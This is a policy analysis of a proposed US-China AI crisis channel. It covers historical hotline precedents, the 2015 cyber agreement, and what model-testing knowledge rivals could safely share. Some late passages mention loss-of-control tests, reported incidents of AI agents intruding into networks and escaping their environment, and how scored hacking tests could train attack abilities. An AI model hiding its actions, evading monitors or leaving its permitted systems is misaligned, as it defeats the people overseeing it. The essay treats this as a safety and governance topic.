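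A record of honest notices would help too. Each time a government reports an embarrassing incident that the other side could not have discovered until later, if at all, its next report becomes more believable and it has more to lose by lying. This is another reason to use the line for small incidents. But there is no record at first, so the first serious warning may be the least credible. A reputation for honesty also offers the least protection when the stakes are highest, because a government on the brink of war might decide that one successful deception is worth losing that reputation.

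### Deliberate operations

A channel would not stop either government from attacking or spying on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic accused Beijing of AI-assisted espionage. If Washington had called about it, Beijing could have denied everything. An innocent government would also have denied it, so Washington would have learned as little from the denial as from the attacker's message in the last version of the port example.

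Karson and Koh would send clearly adversarial incidents that officials have attributed to a state to other mechanisms. That is sensible once officials know who was responsible, but a victim making the first call usually doesn't know whether it is dealing with an accident, a criminal or a spy. The channel would therefore have to take the call and hand the case over later if necessary.

Some emergencies would also move too fast for the channel to help. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings imagine an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. No company would have filed a report by then. For such systems, the two governments would have to rely on limits they had set beforehand and on the judgement of whoever was on duty.

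The channel could even help an attacker, since a false "accident" message might persuade the victim to wait. In the port example, a quarter of the messages are false. The Chinese could limit the damage by disconnecting the port's network even after receiving the call. This would delay some ships, but it would keep out both stray and hostile agents without threatening anyone. It would be worth waiting for the logs before retaliating.

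## How well have earlier hotlines and incident agreements worked?

American and Soviet officials kept using their hotline and incident agreements even when relations were very bad. The record between the United States and China is poorer, because Chinese officials have repeatedly left calls unanswered just after an incident, when American officials most wanted to talk. The two countries' 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-espionage included a hotline and coincided with a large fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun more than a year earlier, and the intrusions later resumed.

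### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore signed a memorandum in 1963 to set up a hotline, which was a teleprinter circuit rather than a telephone line. The memorandum obliged each government to keep its terminal running continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour.

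The leaders first used the line in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. Johnson told Kosygin that aircraft from an American carrier were heading towards the ship only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet or Egyptian commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war on Israel's side. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt.

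This is close to what people hope an AI channel would do. But two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson responded by moving the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day. Neither leader wanted to join the war, so they might well have stayed out of it without a hotline. Ambassadors, however, could hardly have explained the carrier's aircraft in time.

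The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with years of harassment between Soviet and American crews. In May 1967, an American destroyer, the *Walker*, had collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. Each side also had to give three to five days' notice of activities that endangered shipping or aircraft. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them.

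Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), credited the agreement with reducing serious incidents. The timing supports him, and so does the Middle East war of October 1973, when the two countries had roughly 150 ships in the Mediterranean without a serious collision. The officers also kept meeting when relations between their governments were very poor, including in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They shared a professional interest in preventing accidents, which could cost either navy ships and sailors, and they could discuss a captain's bad behaviour without settling who was to blame for the Cold War.

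The agreement did little to prevent deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest their sailing through waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals and use them to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Later treaties added more kinds of notification. Under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, the centres exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023. Vladimir Putin then suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, but Russia said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement.

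Nobody can know how many wars these messages prevented, if any. But because of them, staff at both ends knew how to send a message and recognise a genuine one. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, and on 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The White House later reported no increase in malicious cyber activity on election day. That is thin evidence that the warning worked, because Russia may have planned nothing for that day, and its hackers had already stolen and leaked the Democrats' emails. Still, the link delivered a warning about cyber activity when relations were hostile.

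### The calls China did not answer

The US and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in the late 1990s. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week.

In April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours, American diplomats in Beijing phoned officials they knew but got no answer. The two militaries already had a forum for such cases, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, but it provided for meetings, not an emergency line.

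The United States and China added a defence telephone link in 2008. It connects their defence ministries over a secure circuit, and ministers have used it for calls that their staff arranged beforehand. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had used force against a civilian airship, as China called it, and so had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

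American officials often attribute these silences to the way China makes decisions. A Chinese officer who picks up the phone before the leadership has settled on a position risks contradicting it, so he waits. This explanation fits the first hours of the EP-3 case quite well but fits 2023 badly, because by the time China turned down Austin's call, it had a position that included refusing to talk.

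Beijing has used longer silences in the same way. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between military commanders and the maritime meetings. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes this as suspending the hotline, and says the two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that Austin spoke to a new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in April 2024, one of several contacts then reopening. In September 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, held a video call with the general in charge of China's Southern Theater Command, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head* (2026).

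The two memoranda of 2014 were voluntary and relied less than a hotline does on someone answering a call. One asked each military to notify the other of major activities, such as policy announcements and exercises. The other set rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea, and a 2015 annex added rules for aircraft.

The effect of these agreements is hard to see in the Pentagon's figures. In its 2023 report on China's military, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Pentagon decides what counts as risky, and China would describe many of the same flights as American provocations. American officials reported fewer risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. The rules had not changed, so the decline probably came from Chinese orders, which followed the state of the relationship.

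### Does a crisis line encourage risky patrols?

China objects to crisis lines because it believes they make American patrols near its coast safer and therefore more likely. By this argument, an American commander has less reason to keep his aircraft away if a phone call can contain the consequences of a collision. The usual comparison is with a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the way to avoid incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft not to come so close. He asked why the incidents all happened near China and not near other countries.

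At the same conference, Austin replied that talking was a necessity, not a reward for good behaviour. American officials also say that US ships and aircraft operate where international law allows, and would do so whether or not Beijing answered their calls.

The Chinese argument is logically sound, since people do take more risks when they feel protected, but there's little sign that American patrols depend on how well the crisis lines work. The patrols continued through the months in 2022 and 2023 when China was refusing to talk. If the refusal was meant to deter them, it failed, and it left both sides less able to control an accident.

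Li's point about who bears the danger is stronger. American and Soviet ships met on oceans that both navies used, whereas Chinese and American forces mostly meet near China. Beijing may therefore see the risk of a collision as useful pressure on the Americans, who could avoid it by leaving. An agreement that removed the risk would also remove that pressure, which would explain why rules much like those of 1972 have had less effect between China and the United States.

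A similar objection could apply to AI. If an American company's agents repeatedly entered Chinese networks, Chinese officials might fairly complain that sending a notice after each intrusion let the company keep testing carelessly. Repeated notices would have to come with evidence that the company had changed its tests.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-espionage

Some analysts who spoke to Chen before the Beijing summit suggested that the two countries promise to reduce malicious activity using AI, on the model of their 2015 cyber agreement. That agreement is the closest precedent because it concerned computer intrusions, included a hotline and came out of a summit with Xi in Washington.

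American companies and officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers were stealing designs and negotiating plans. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers for hacking American companies, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. In August 2015, news outlets reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate for several days, and on 25 September Obama and Xi announced a deal.

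In 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement allowed spying for national security, so it did not cover the theft, discovered that year, of records on more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office. Because the ban depended on intent, a Chinese agency that stole the plans of an aircraft engine could say it wanted them for the air force, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a state manufacturer had received a copy. If a contractor carried out the theft, the government could also deny that it had knowingly supported it.

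Each side also promised to respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious activity coming from its territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the responses. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security would lead the American side, and China's police and state security ministries would take part. The hotline was meant for officials to ask why a request had stalled, which is useful but a much more limited purpose than preventing a war.

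The ministers met in December 2015 and twice in 2016, the year the hotline began operating. Neither government has published a record of how often officials used it. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

The best evidence on whether China kept its promise came from private companies. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security firm FireEye examined break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its government. It counted about 60 active compromises of corporate networks in February 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016, a fall of more than 80%.

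FireEye found that the decline in Chinese hacking began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the September 2015 agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused the early part of the decline. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which brought military hackers under tighter control, and to American pressure, including the indictments and public exposure of the hackers. Xi was also running an anti-corruption campaign, and officers who stole secrets for companies on the side would have been an obvious target. He may therefore have agreed to stop something he was already trying to stop for his own reasons.

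The counts have weaknesses too. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, largely at its own clients, and it thought the remaining groups had become more focused and careful, so some of the apparent fall could be due to better concealment. The figures also covered break-ins of every kind, including those the agreement allowed. But concealment is unlikely to explain all of such a large fall, and the numbers stayed low for at least eight months after the deal. The agreement probably helped keep them low by making a relapse more embarrassing for Xi and more likely to bring sanctions.

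Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to China had tried to enter the networks of seven American technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the announcement. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside China's state security ministry to steal from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. Beijing denied the accusation. Much of the hacking had apparently moved from the army to the ministry, whose hackers were harder to catch.

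The relapse came as the two countries entered a trade war. Once Washington was imposing tariffs anyway, the threat of sanctions lost much of its force, and the ministers who might have complained to each other had stopped meeting. So the 2015 agreement seems to have worked for as long as it suited Xi's plans at home and he had something to lose by breaking it. Beijing would give up less by promising to warn of AI accidents, since it would not lose any source of intelligence. A promise to prevent the misuse of AI would again raise the problem of judging intent.

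The security firms mattered because they gave Washington a rough count that didn't depend on China's word. An AI channel would have no similar independent source for accidents that a government doesn't report, unless the victim notices one and traces it.

### The military memorandum promised in September 2026

The Chinese and American militaries discussed better channels of communication in the months before Xi's state visit, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported that they wanted contacts between presidents, between ministers and between front-line commanders. The most important new link would connect the American command in the Pacific to China's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan.

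On 26 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the two countries' militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The pledge appeared in a closing paragraph, outside the eight numbered results that included the AI channel. ABC News opened its report by attributing the pledge to both governments, but the White House left it out of its own list. By 27 September, neither the Pentagon nor its Pacific command had confirmed it, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Taiwan's United Daily News. The pledge therefore has a weaker basis than the AI channel, which appears in both governments' texts.

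The ministry also did not say whether the memorandum would create a new line, set procedures for the existing ones or define which incidents call for consultation. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Hawaii told the South China Morning Post that a memorandum would not settle the strategic disagreements, but that commanders who talk can better understand what the other side is doing.

The militaries have met twice since then. On 2 and 3 November their working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington. Cynthia Carras, who is responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia in the Pentagon's policy office, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese. They agreed on the importance of "practical communication measures" and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026),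 which reprinted the Pentagon's account. China's defence ministry did not comment until 13 November, when its spokesman, Chen Xi, said the group had met for the fourth time and had discussed avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, in remarks published by Xinhua. Neither account mentions a finished memorandum.

From 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, US and Chinese naval officers met in Shanghai under the 1998 maritime agreement. They reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). It was their second meeting of the year, after one in Hawaii in May. This routine work deserves more credit than it gets because it resembles the navy reviews of the 1970s.

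Progress on the memorandum has been slow. According to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting in mid-November, China proposed the memorandum and is keen on it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, still described it as unfinished. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Paparo may visit China soon, which would be a natural occasion for signing, but IBTimes UK reported in early November that neither government had confirmed the trip.

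American officials complained for 20 years that China would not talk in a crisis. China is now reportedly pressing for a crisis memorandum, and officials in Washington cannot agree on it. Beijing may have concluded that the risk around Taiwan has grown too large to be useful. It may also want wording that discourages American patrols. That would help to explain the argument in Washington over the document's scope, although the reports do not say what the argument is about. Americans have reason to be wary of promises, because Hegseth and Dong Jun had already agreed to set up military channels when they met in Malaysia in October 2025, according to UA.News.

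### Which features went with use

| Line or forum | Traffic between crises | People at each end | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Hourly tests | Duty operators, serving the leaders | The leaders used it in 1967 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Signals between ships, yearly reviews | Naval officers | Reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Thousands of notifications | Duty staff | Washington sent a cyber warning in 2016 |
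| US-China maritime agreement, 1998 | Regular meetings | Naval officers | China cancelled meetings in 2022 |
| US-China defence telephone link, 2008 | Occasional scheduled calls | Defence ministers | China declined a call in 2023 |
| US-China cyber dialogue, 2015 | Requests for help with cases | Police and security officials | Meetings lapsed after 2017 |

The hotlines that governments used in crises also carried routine traffic and had professional staff. An AI channel would need more than these, since the US-China maritime agreement had regular meetings of naval officers and China still cancelled them over Taiwan. Taking part was politically easier for the Soviets. A Soviet admiral could attend a review of collisions without seeming to concede anything to the United States. Chinese leaders have treated military contact as a sign of good relations, so continuing it after Pelosi's visit to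 Taiwan or the 2023 balloon incident would have looked like accepting what the United States had done. As long as they see contact that way, better staff and more frequent tests will help only in crises that Beijing does not want to protest about.

An AI accident might be one of those. In the cases made public in 2026, the agents that went astray belonged to American companies. If one of them entered a Chinese network, the American caller would be admitting a mistake, which should be easier for a Chinese official to listen to than a complaint about a balloon. Belgrade is a counterexample, because Clinton was calling to apologise. But Americans had killed three Chinese citizens there, crowds were attacking the US embassy in Beijing, and Clinton wanted to speak to Jiang himself. A written notice about a breached server, sent from one duty desk to another, would attract much less attention,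 and nobody would have to answer a phone call.

None of these features is yet confirmed for the AI channel. The September texts do not call for messages between incidents, and nobody has publicly named the staff. On 17 November, the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) listed a direct line for AI emergencies among the subjects that Bessent and He Lifeng still planned to discuss in Shenzhen. How much answering would hurt a government politically will stay unknown until there is an incident, and will probably depend on how many people die and what else the two governments are disputing at the time.

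Routine test messages would be the easiest of these to add. If China stopped answering them, Washington would at least find out before an emergency.

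## Who would discuss model testing, and what could they safely share?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI talks, but neither man's staff specialises in testing AI models. The specialists work at CAISI, American nuclear laboratories and a few Chinese institutes, and none of them can commit a government to anything. They could safely share a good deal about how they design tests and record accidents. But they would have to withhold the tasks, answers and scoring software used to test for dangerous abilities, because a developer could use them to train a model in those abilities.

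### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, which set out a roadmap for the talks in June 2026, calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap". It argues that officials who understand model testing have little power in either country, and that powerful officials cannot do the testing themselves.

Suppose a Chinese negotiator asks how well a model must do on a hacking test before Washington considers it too dangerous to release. An expert from CAISI could explain what a given score means but could not say what the government would do about it. Bessent could, but he would have to trust the expert's explanation of the score.

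Governments have usually dealt with this by sending scientists along with the diplomats, as Washington and Moscow did in their nuclear talks. That would help here too, if governments first decided which scientists to send and what they could say. According to the Center, they had not done so by June. The Center nonetheless regards mistrust and rivalry as fundamental.

| Job | United States | China |
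|---|---|---|
| Leading the AI talks | Treasury, with the trade representative | He Lifeng, through the trade consultations |
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes |
| Approving a release | No agency | Cyberspace Administration |
| Expertise in hacking | National Security Agency | Ministries of state security and public security |
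| Arms-control diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |

### Who could speak for Washington

Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He is in charge of the AI talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations Trump assigned him. His department, the Treasury, has rarely had much influence on AI policy, and the Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to handle all the agencies that will want to take part.

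CAISI has the best claim to a place in talks on model testing. It knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the government, and the main American developers let it examine their models. But it can only make recommendations, and its political position is weak. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. A Chinese tester would have reason to doubt that an understanding with CAISI would last.

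The National Security Agency (NSA) has more influence and a good deal of AI expertise. But it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and its director also commands the military's cyber forces. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to tell the agency about their weak points or believe what it told them. The Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the first rounds of talks.

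The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House. He has tried to make his office the lead agency on frontier models, though it mostly deals with network defence and has little to do with biology or how models behave.

The Energy Department is an easily overlooked candidate for these discussions. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They also worked with Anthropic to develop a classifier, a program that picks out dangerous nuclear questions, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. The laboratories have thus found a way to share a safeguard while keeping the weapons knowledge behind it secret. An exchange with China would require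 roughly the same thing, though sharing with American companies is much easier.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was supposed to bring some of these agencies together. It encourages developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, though they can decline. The national-security agencies, working with CAISI, set a classified standard test of hacking ability, and a model's result determines whether the order covers it.

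The order probably makes the American government better informed by bringing people who understand testing closer to people with power. But it also makes part of the work secret, which probably makes the talks harder. An official who has seen the benchmark may be unable to discuss it with most American companies, let alone with a Chinese delegation.

The US government can act abruptly even though it has no power to approve releases. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it used export rules to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable. The US didn't really have a procedure for risky models, so an American delegation would find it difficult to explain one after this episode.

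### Who could speak for Beijing

China Central Television reported in September that China's commerce ministry had named He and Bessent as the two leads for AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry also placed the dialogue under the existing trade consultations and said the follow-up would stay there. Fakti.bg's *Besant proposes new mechanism for artificial intelligence between the US and China*, which draws on a Reuters account, reports that He brought China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, to the New York session. None of these reports mentions a model tester on either side.

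In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Cai sits on the Communist Party commission above the Cyberspace Administration, so he would have brought more authority over AI regulation than He Lifeng, whose connections are in trade, finance and economic planning. He Lifeng can probably get a message to Xi, but he would have to ask agencies run by other people for almost anything technical.

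The commerce ministry can restrict exports, though the state planning commission may overrule it on strategic technology. The foreign ministry, which led the Chinese side in Geneva, represents China abroad on AI. It lacks the rank, money and technical staff to direct the other ministries, and relies on outside scholars, especially at Tsinghua University.

The Cyberspace Administration of China requires developers to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment. No American agency has this power, and the equivalent check in the United States is voluntary. But the administration is mainly concerned with online content, public opinion and data, so officials who are good at finding forbidden political answers may know little about viruses or rogue AI agents. The state security and public security ministries know far more about hacking, but they would be unwelcome in an American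 testing laboratory, just as the NSA would be in a Chinese one.

China's best-known safety researchers belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes founded in February 2025. Several members test models, though the network itself doesn't. Singer reports that one of these members, Shanghai AI Laboratory, has developed tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his own company's.

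Pairing CnAISDA with CAISI would be awkward because CnAISDA is a network and CAISI is a government agency. One of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has also been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. The Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations, joins the Chinese team. That would presumably mean Beijing wants a technical discussion.

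The delegations may already have changed. In November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next AI dialogue for the 27th. It said their teams had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person, again through the trade channel. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place or who attended.

### Exchange, crisis mechanism or negotiation?

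People who want these talks disagree about what the delegates should try to do. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and tell each other how they test models and reduce risks, with neither having to give anything up in return. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" discussion and action, meaning that each country does what it already thinks wise without waiting for the other.

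This plan's strength is that it requires little trust. If a Chinese institute explained a better way to test a biology model, CAISI could try the method itself and see whether it worked, whatever it thought of Beijing's motives. Neither government would be making promises, so neither could accuse the other of breaking one.

But delegates who aren't negotiating anything will tend to share information they lose nothing by revealing, and developers already publish much of that. Parallel action doesn't help either when safety measures put a company at a disadvantage. A company that delays a model for a month to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so both may rush even if both would prefer to wait. Sharing advice on how to test won't remove that pressure.

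Paul Triolo wants a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments would define red lines, or acts that neither side should commit, covering AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft and use by third parties. The case for starting here is that an accident could happen before the two sides trust each other. Officials on a crisis line would also need the red lines to judge what counts as serious.

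MacCarthy and Schonander replied in July that Triolo's plan was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Within about ten weeks, the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, so they were too pessimistic about that half of the plan, but they still seem right about the red lines. Both governments spy through computer networks and neither will rule it out, and a red line against model theft would reopen the argument over whether Chinese developers copy American models. A vague red line is also dangerous, because a government may go right up to where it thinks the line is and find that the other side drew it elsewhere.

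Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, has the most ambitious goal. He wants agreements that would probably put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". This at least addresses the problem of the company that can't wait a month, because if both countries required the delay, the company wouldn't lose customers to competitors in the other country by waiting.

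Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating, and nobody has one yet. McGuire's wording also suggests that China would give up more than the United States, which Beijing seems unlikely to accept, especially while he also wants tighter chip controls. By September, McGuire himself had low expectations.

The three plans are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines might come up once the two sides have rebuilt some trust, and they would let either side get in touch between meetings if something urgent happened. They and McGuire agree on keeping chip controls out of the safety talks. The main disagreement is over whether technical meetings build trust. If they do, an exchange is a good way to begin, but otherwise the two governments could spend years sharing slides while companies release increasingly dangerous models.

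In November, Bessent planned an exchange on testing and a channel for alerts, but no limits. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing for the Chinese business magazine Caixin that month, argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Talks on that subject could start as an exchange and end in a common rule, so they would be a decent test of whether exchanges lead to common rules.

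### Why a test can teach what it measures

To test whether a model can break into a water utility's control network, CAISI's engineers might build a copy of such a network on isolated computers and hide a short code on the machine that runs the pumps. The model passes if it retrieves the code. Most models would fail completely, so the engineers could divide the attack into eight stages and award a mark for each. They could also write out a full solution to prove that the task is possible.

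If CAISI gave this test to a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory could use it to check its own models, which is the purpose of an exchange. But the test's written solution is also a set of instructions for attacking a water utility, and even the list of stages would save an attacker some planning.

The scoring software may be the most useful part, because a developer could use it to teach a model the task as well as to test it. The developer could let the model attempt the task 10,000 times and, after each round, adjust the model to make the more successful attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, a standard way to train models. Scoring each stage makes this training much easier, because a model that never reaches the pumps can still learn from getting a little further.

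The pass mark gives something away too. If Washington worries only when a model completes six stages, Beijing learns roughly what American defenders think they can handle. The Asia Society gives a similar reason for the secrecy of the benchmark in the June order, since a published threshold could reveal sensitive information about attack and defence. (An American test of this kind would be just as useful to an American developer with bad intentions, so the problem isn't only about China.)

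Singer therefore wants the two sides to discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before release. He does not want them to explain how they use prompts to extract sensitive data from models, or to share the specialised knowledge they use in fields such as biology. He also wants developers to help the government understand what a given disclosure would reveal. That is sensible, although the companies have their own secrets to protect and may label too much as sensitive.

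What remains is still useful. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing the attack on any one attempt. A laboratory that tries once will probably report that the model can't do it. A laboratory that makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92), and will probably report that the model can. Their reports would conflict even though both laboratories were honest and tested the same model. An agreement on how many attempts to make, how long each may last and which tools the model may use would remove much of this confusion without helping anyone attack a pump.

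These rules don't show whether the other side's hidden tasks are any good. A laboratory could make 50 attempts at an easy test, or at one no model could pass, and report whatever result it wanted. Sharing methods helps people who already want to test properly, but it can't expose those who don't.

Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Depending on how the final rules define a tool, a Chinese laboratory might need a licence to share a serious hacking test.

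### Which subjects are worth the risk?

Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues took up this question in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They looked at why rival states have cooperated on strategic technologies, using existing US-China cooperation in AI as a case study. They also considered how far cooperation in different areas of safety research might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one partner a chance to harm the other. They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for such cooperation.

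Their answer rests on technical judgement, since nobody has measured how much leaks from a joint project. Their first risk deserves more attention than it usually gets. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it also makes the model a better product and perhaps a better weapon. The table applies similar reasoning to subjects the two governments might discuss.

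| Subject | Likely benefit | What could leak | A reasonable start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report forms | High, once the channel opens | Very little from a blank form | Agree on one form |
| Tests for biological misuse | High | Expert knowledge in the questions and answers | Compare test designs |
| Tests for cyber misuse | High | Attack methods, weak points, pass marks | Compare only the rules for running tests |
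| Securing open-weight models | High | Ways to remove safeguards | Share defensive research |
| Tests for loss of control | High and rising | Details of how a developer monitors its agents | Compare scenarios and failures |
| Verification | Low now, high if limits come | Little from research, a lot from inspections | Do joint research |

The two sides should start with a common incident form. The channel will need one anyway, and it doesn't commit either side to a view of the other's politics. Drafting it could also reveal disagreements early, such as whether to include the company's name.

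Biological misuse may be easier to discuss than hacking, since both governments hack but neither wants a terrorist to have a pathogen. For this reason, the Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and similar weapons may offer the most workable early agenda. Suspicion over Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure makes cyber operations much more sensitive. Tests of models' nuclear knowledge may still be hard to share, because the American laboratories' questions are secret and a reader might learn which steps matter even from a list of what the classifier blocks.

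Of the topics in the table, open-weight models seem to offer the most benefit for the least risk. Nearly all Chinese models are open-weight, and nobody knows a reliable way to stop users from removing the safeguards. Research on stronger safeguards would protect both Chinese users and Americans who run Chinese models. It would reveal little, since anyone who downloads a model can already experiment on it.

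Discussing model testing could still cause political friction. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to stop publishing models as an attempt to hold back its industry. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has similarly said that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange.

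Tests for loss of control check, for example, whether an agent hides what it is doing, evades its monitors or leaves the computers it is supposed to stay on. The intrusions by OpenAI's agents made this subject much more concrete. Developers would benefit from hearing how another company's agent escaped, particularly if their own test environment had the same gap. A full account of the monitoring system would also help an intruder, so the company sharing it would have to leave parts out.

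Leaked test details can cause problems even if no rival state uses them. If a detailed description of a test gets onto the internet, a future model may be trained on it and recognise the test, and laboratories would then have to write a new one. That is a reason to share these scenarios privately, even between people who trust each other completely.

Joint research on verification would show whether Trump's officials are right to doubt that anyone could verify an agreement, even though verification itself has little use until there are limits to verify. A good precedent is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, to test ways of checking a treaty that had gone unratified since the 1970s. Both countries ratified it in 1990. An explosion is easier to measure than a dangerous ability in a model,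 which may show up only when somebody finds the right way to ask for it. Inspectors might also need access to chips or to the model itself, which both sides would resist.

Cai's list of subjects for a reciprocal exchange also includes ways to detect faked videos and to label where content came from. Hardly anyone would object to sharing these on security grounds. Sharing them would do little about the most serious risks, but it might suit a first meeting between people who have never worked together.

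Disputes over access to models could spoil even a careful exchange. Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, but many in Washington hear this as a demand for American technology. Americans don't have the same problem, because they can download most Chinese models. So if both sides shared results on their own best models, China would probably learn more than the United States. An American negotiator could reasonably ask for something in return, which would turn the exchange into a negotiation.

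### Where Chinese and American priorities overlap

To find common ground between the two countries, Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues analysed more than 40 US and Chinese government policies and company documents in their original languages for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They used a modified version of AGORA, an archive that sorts AI rules by subject, to compare the risks and proposed responses in these documents.

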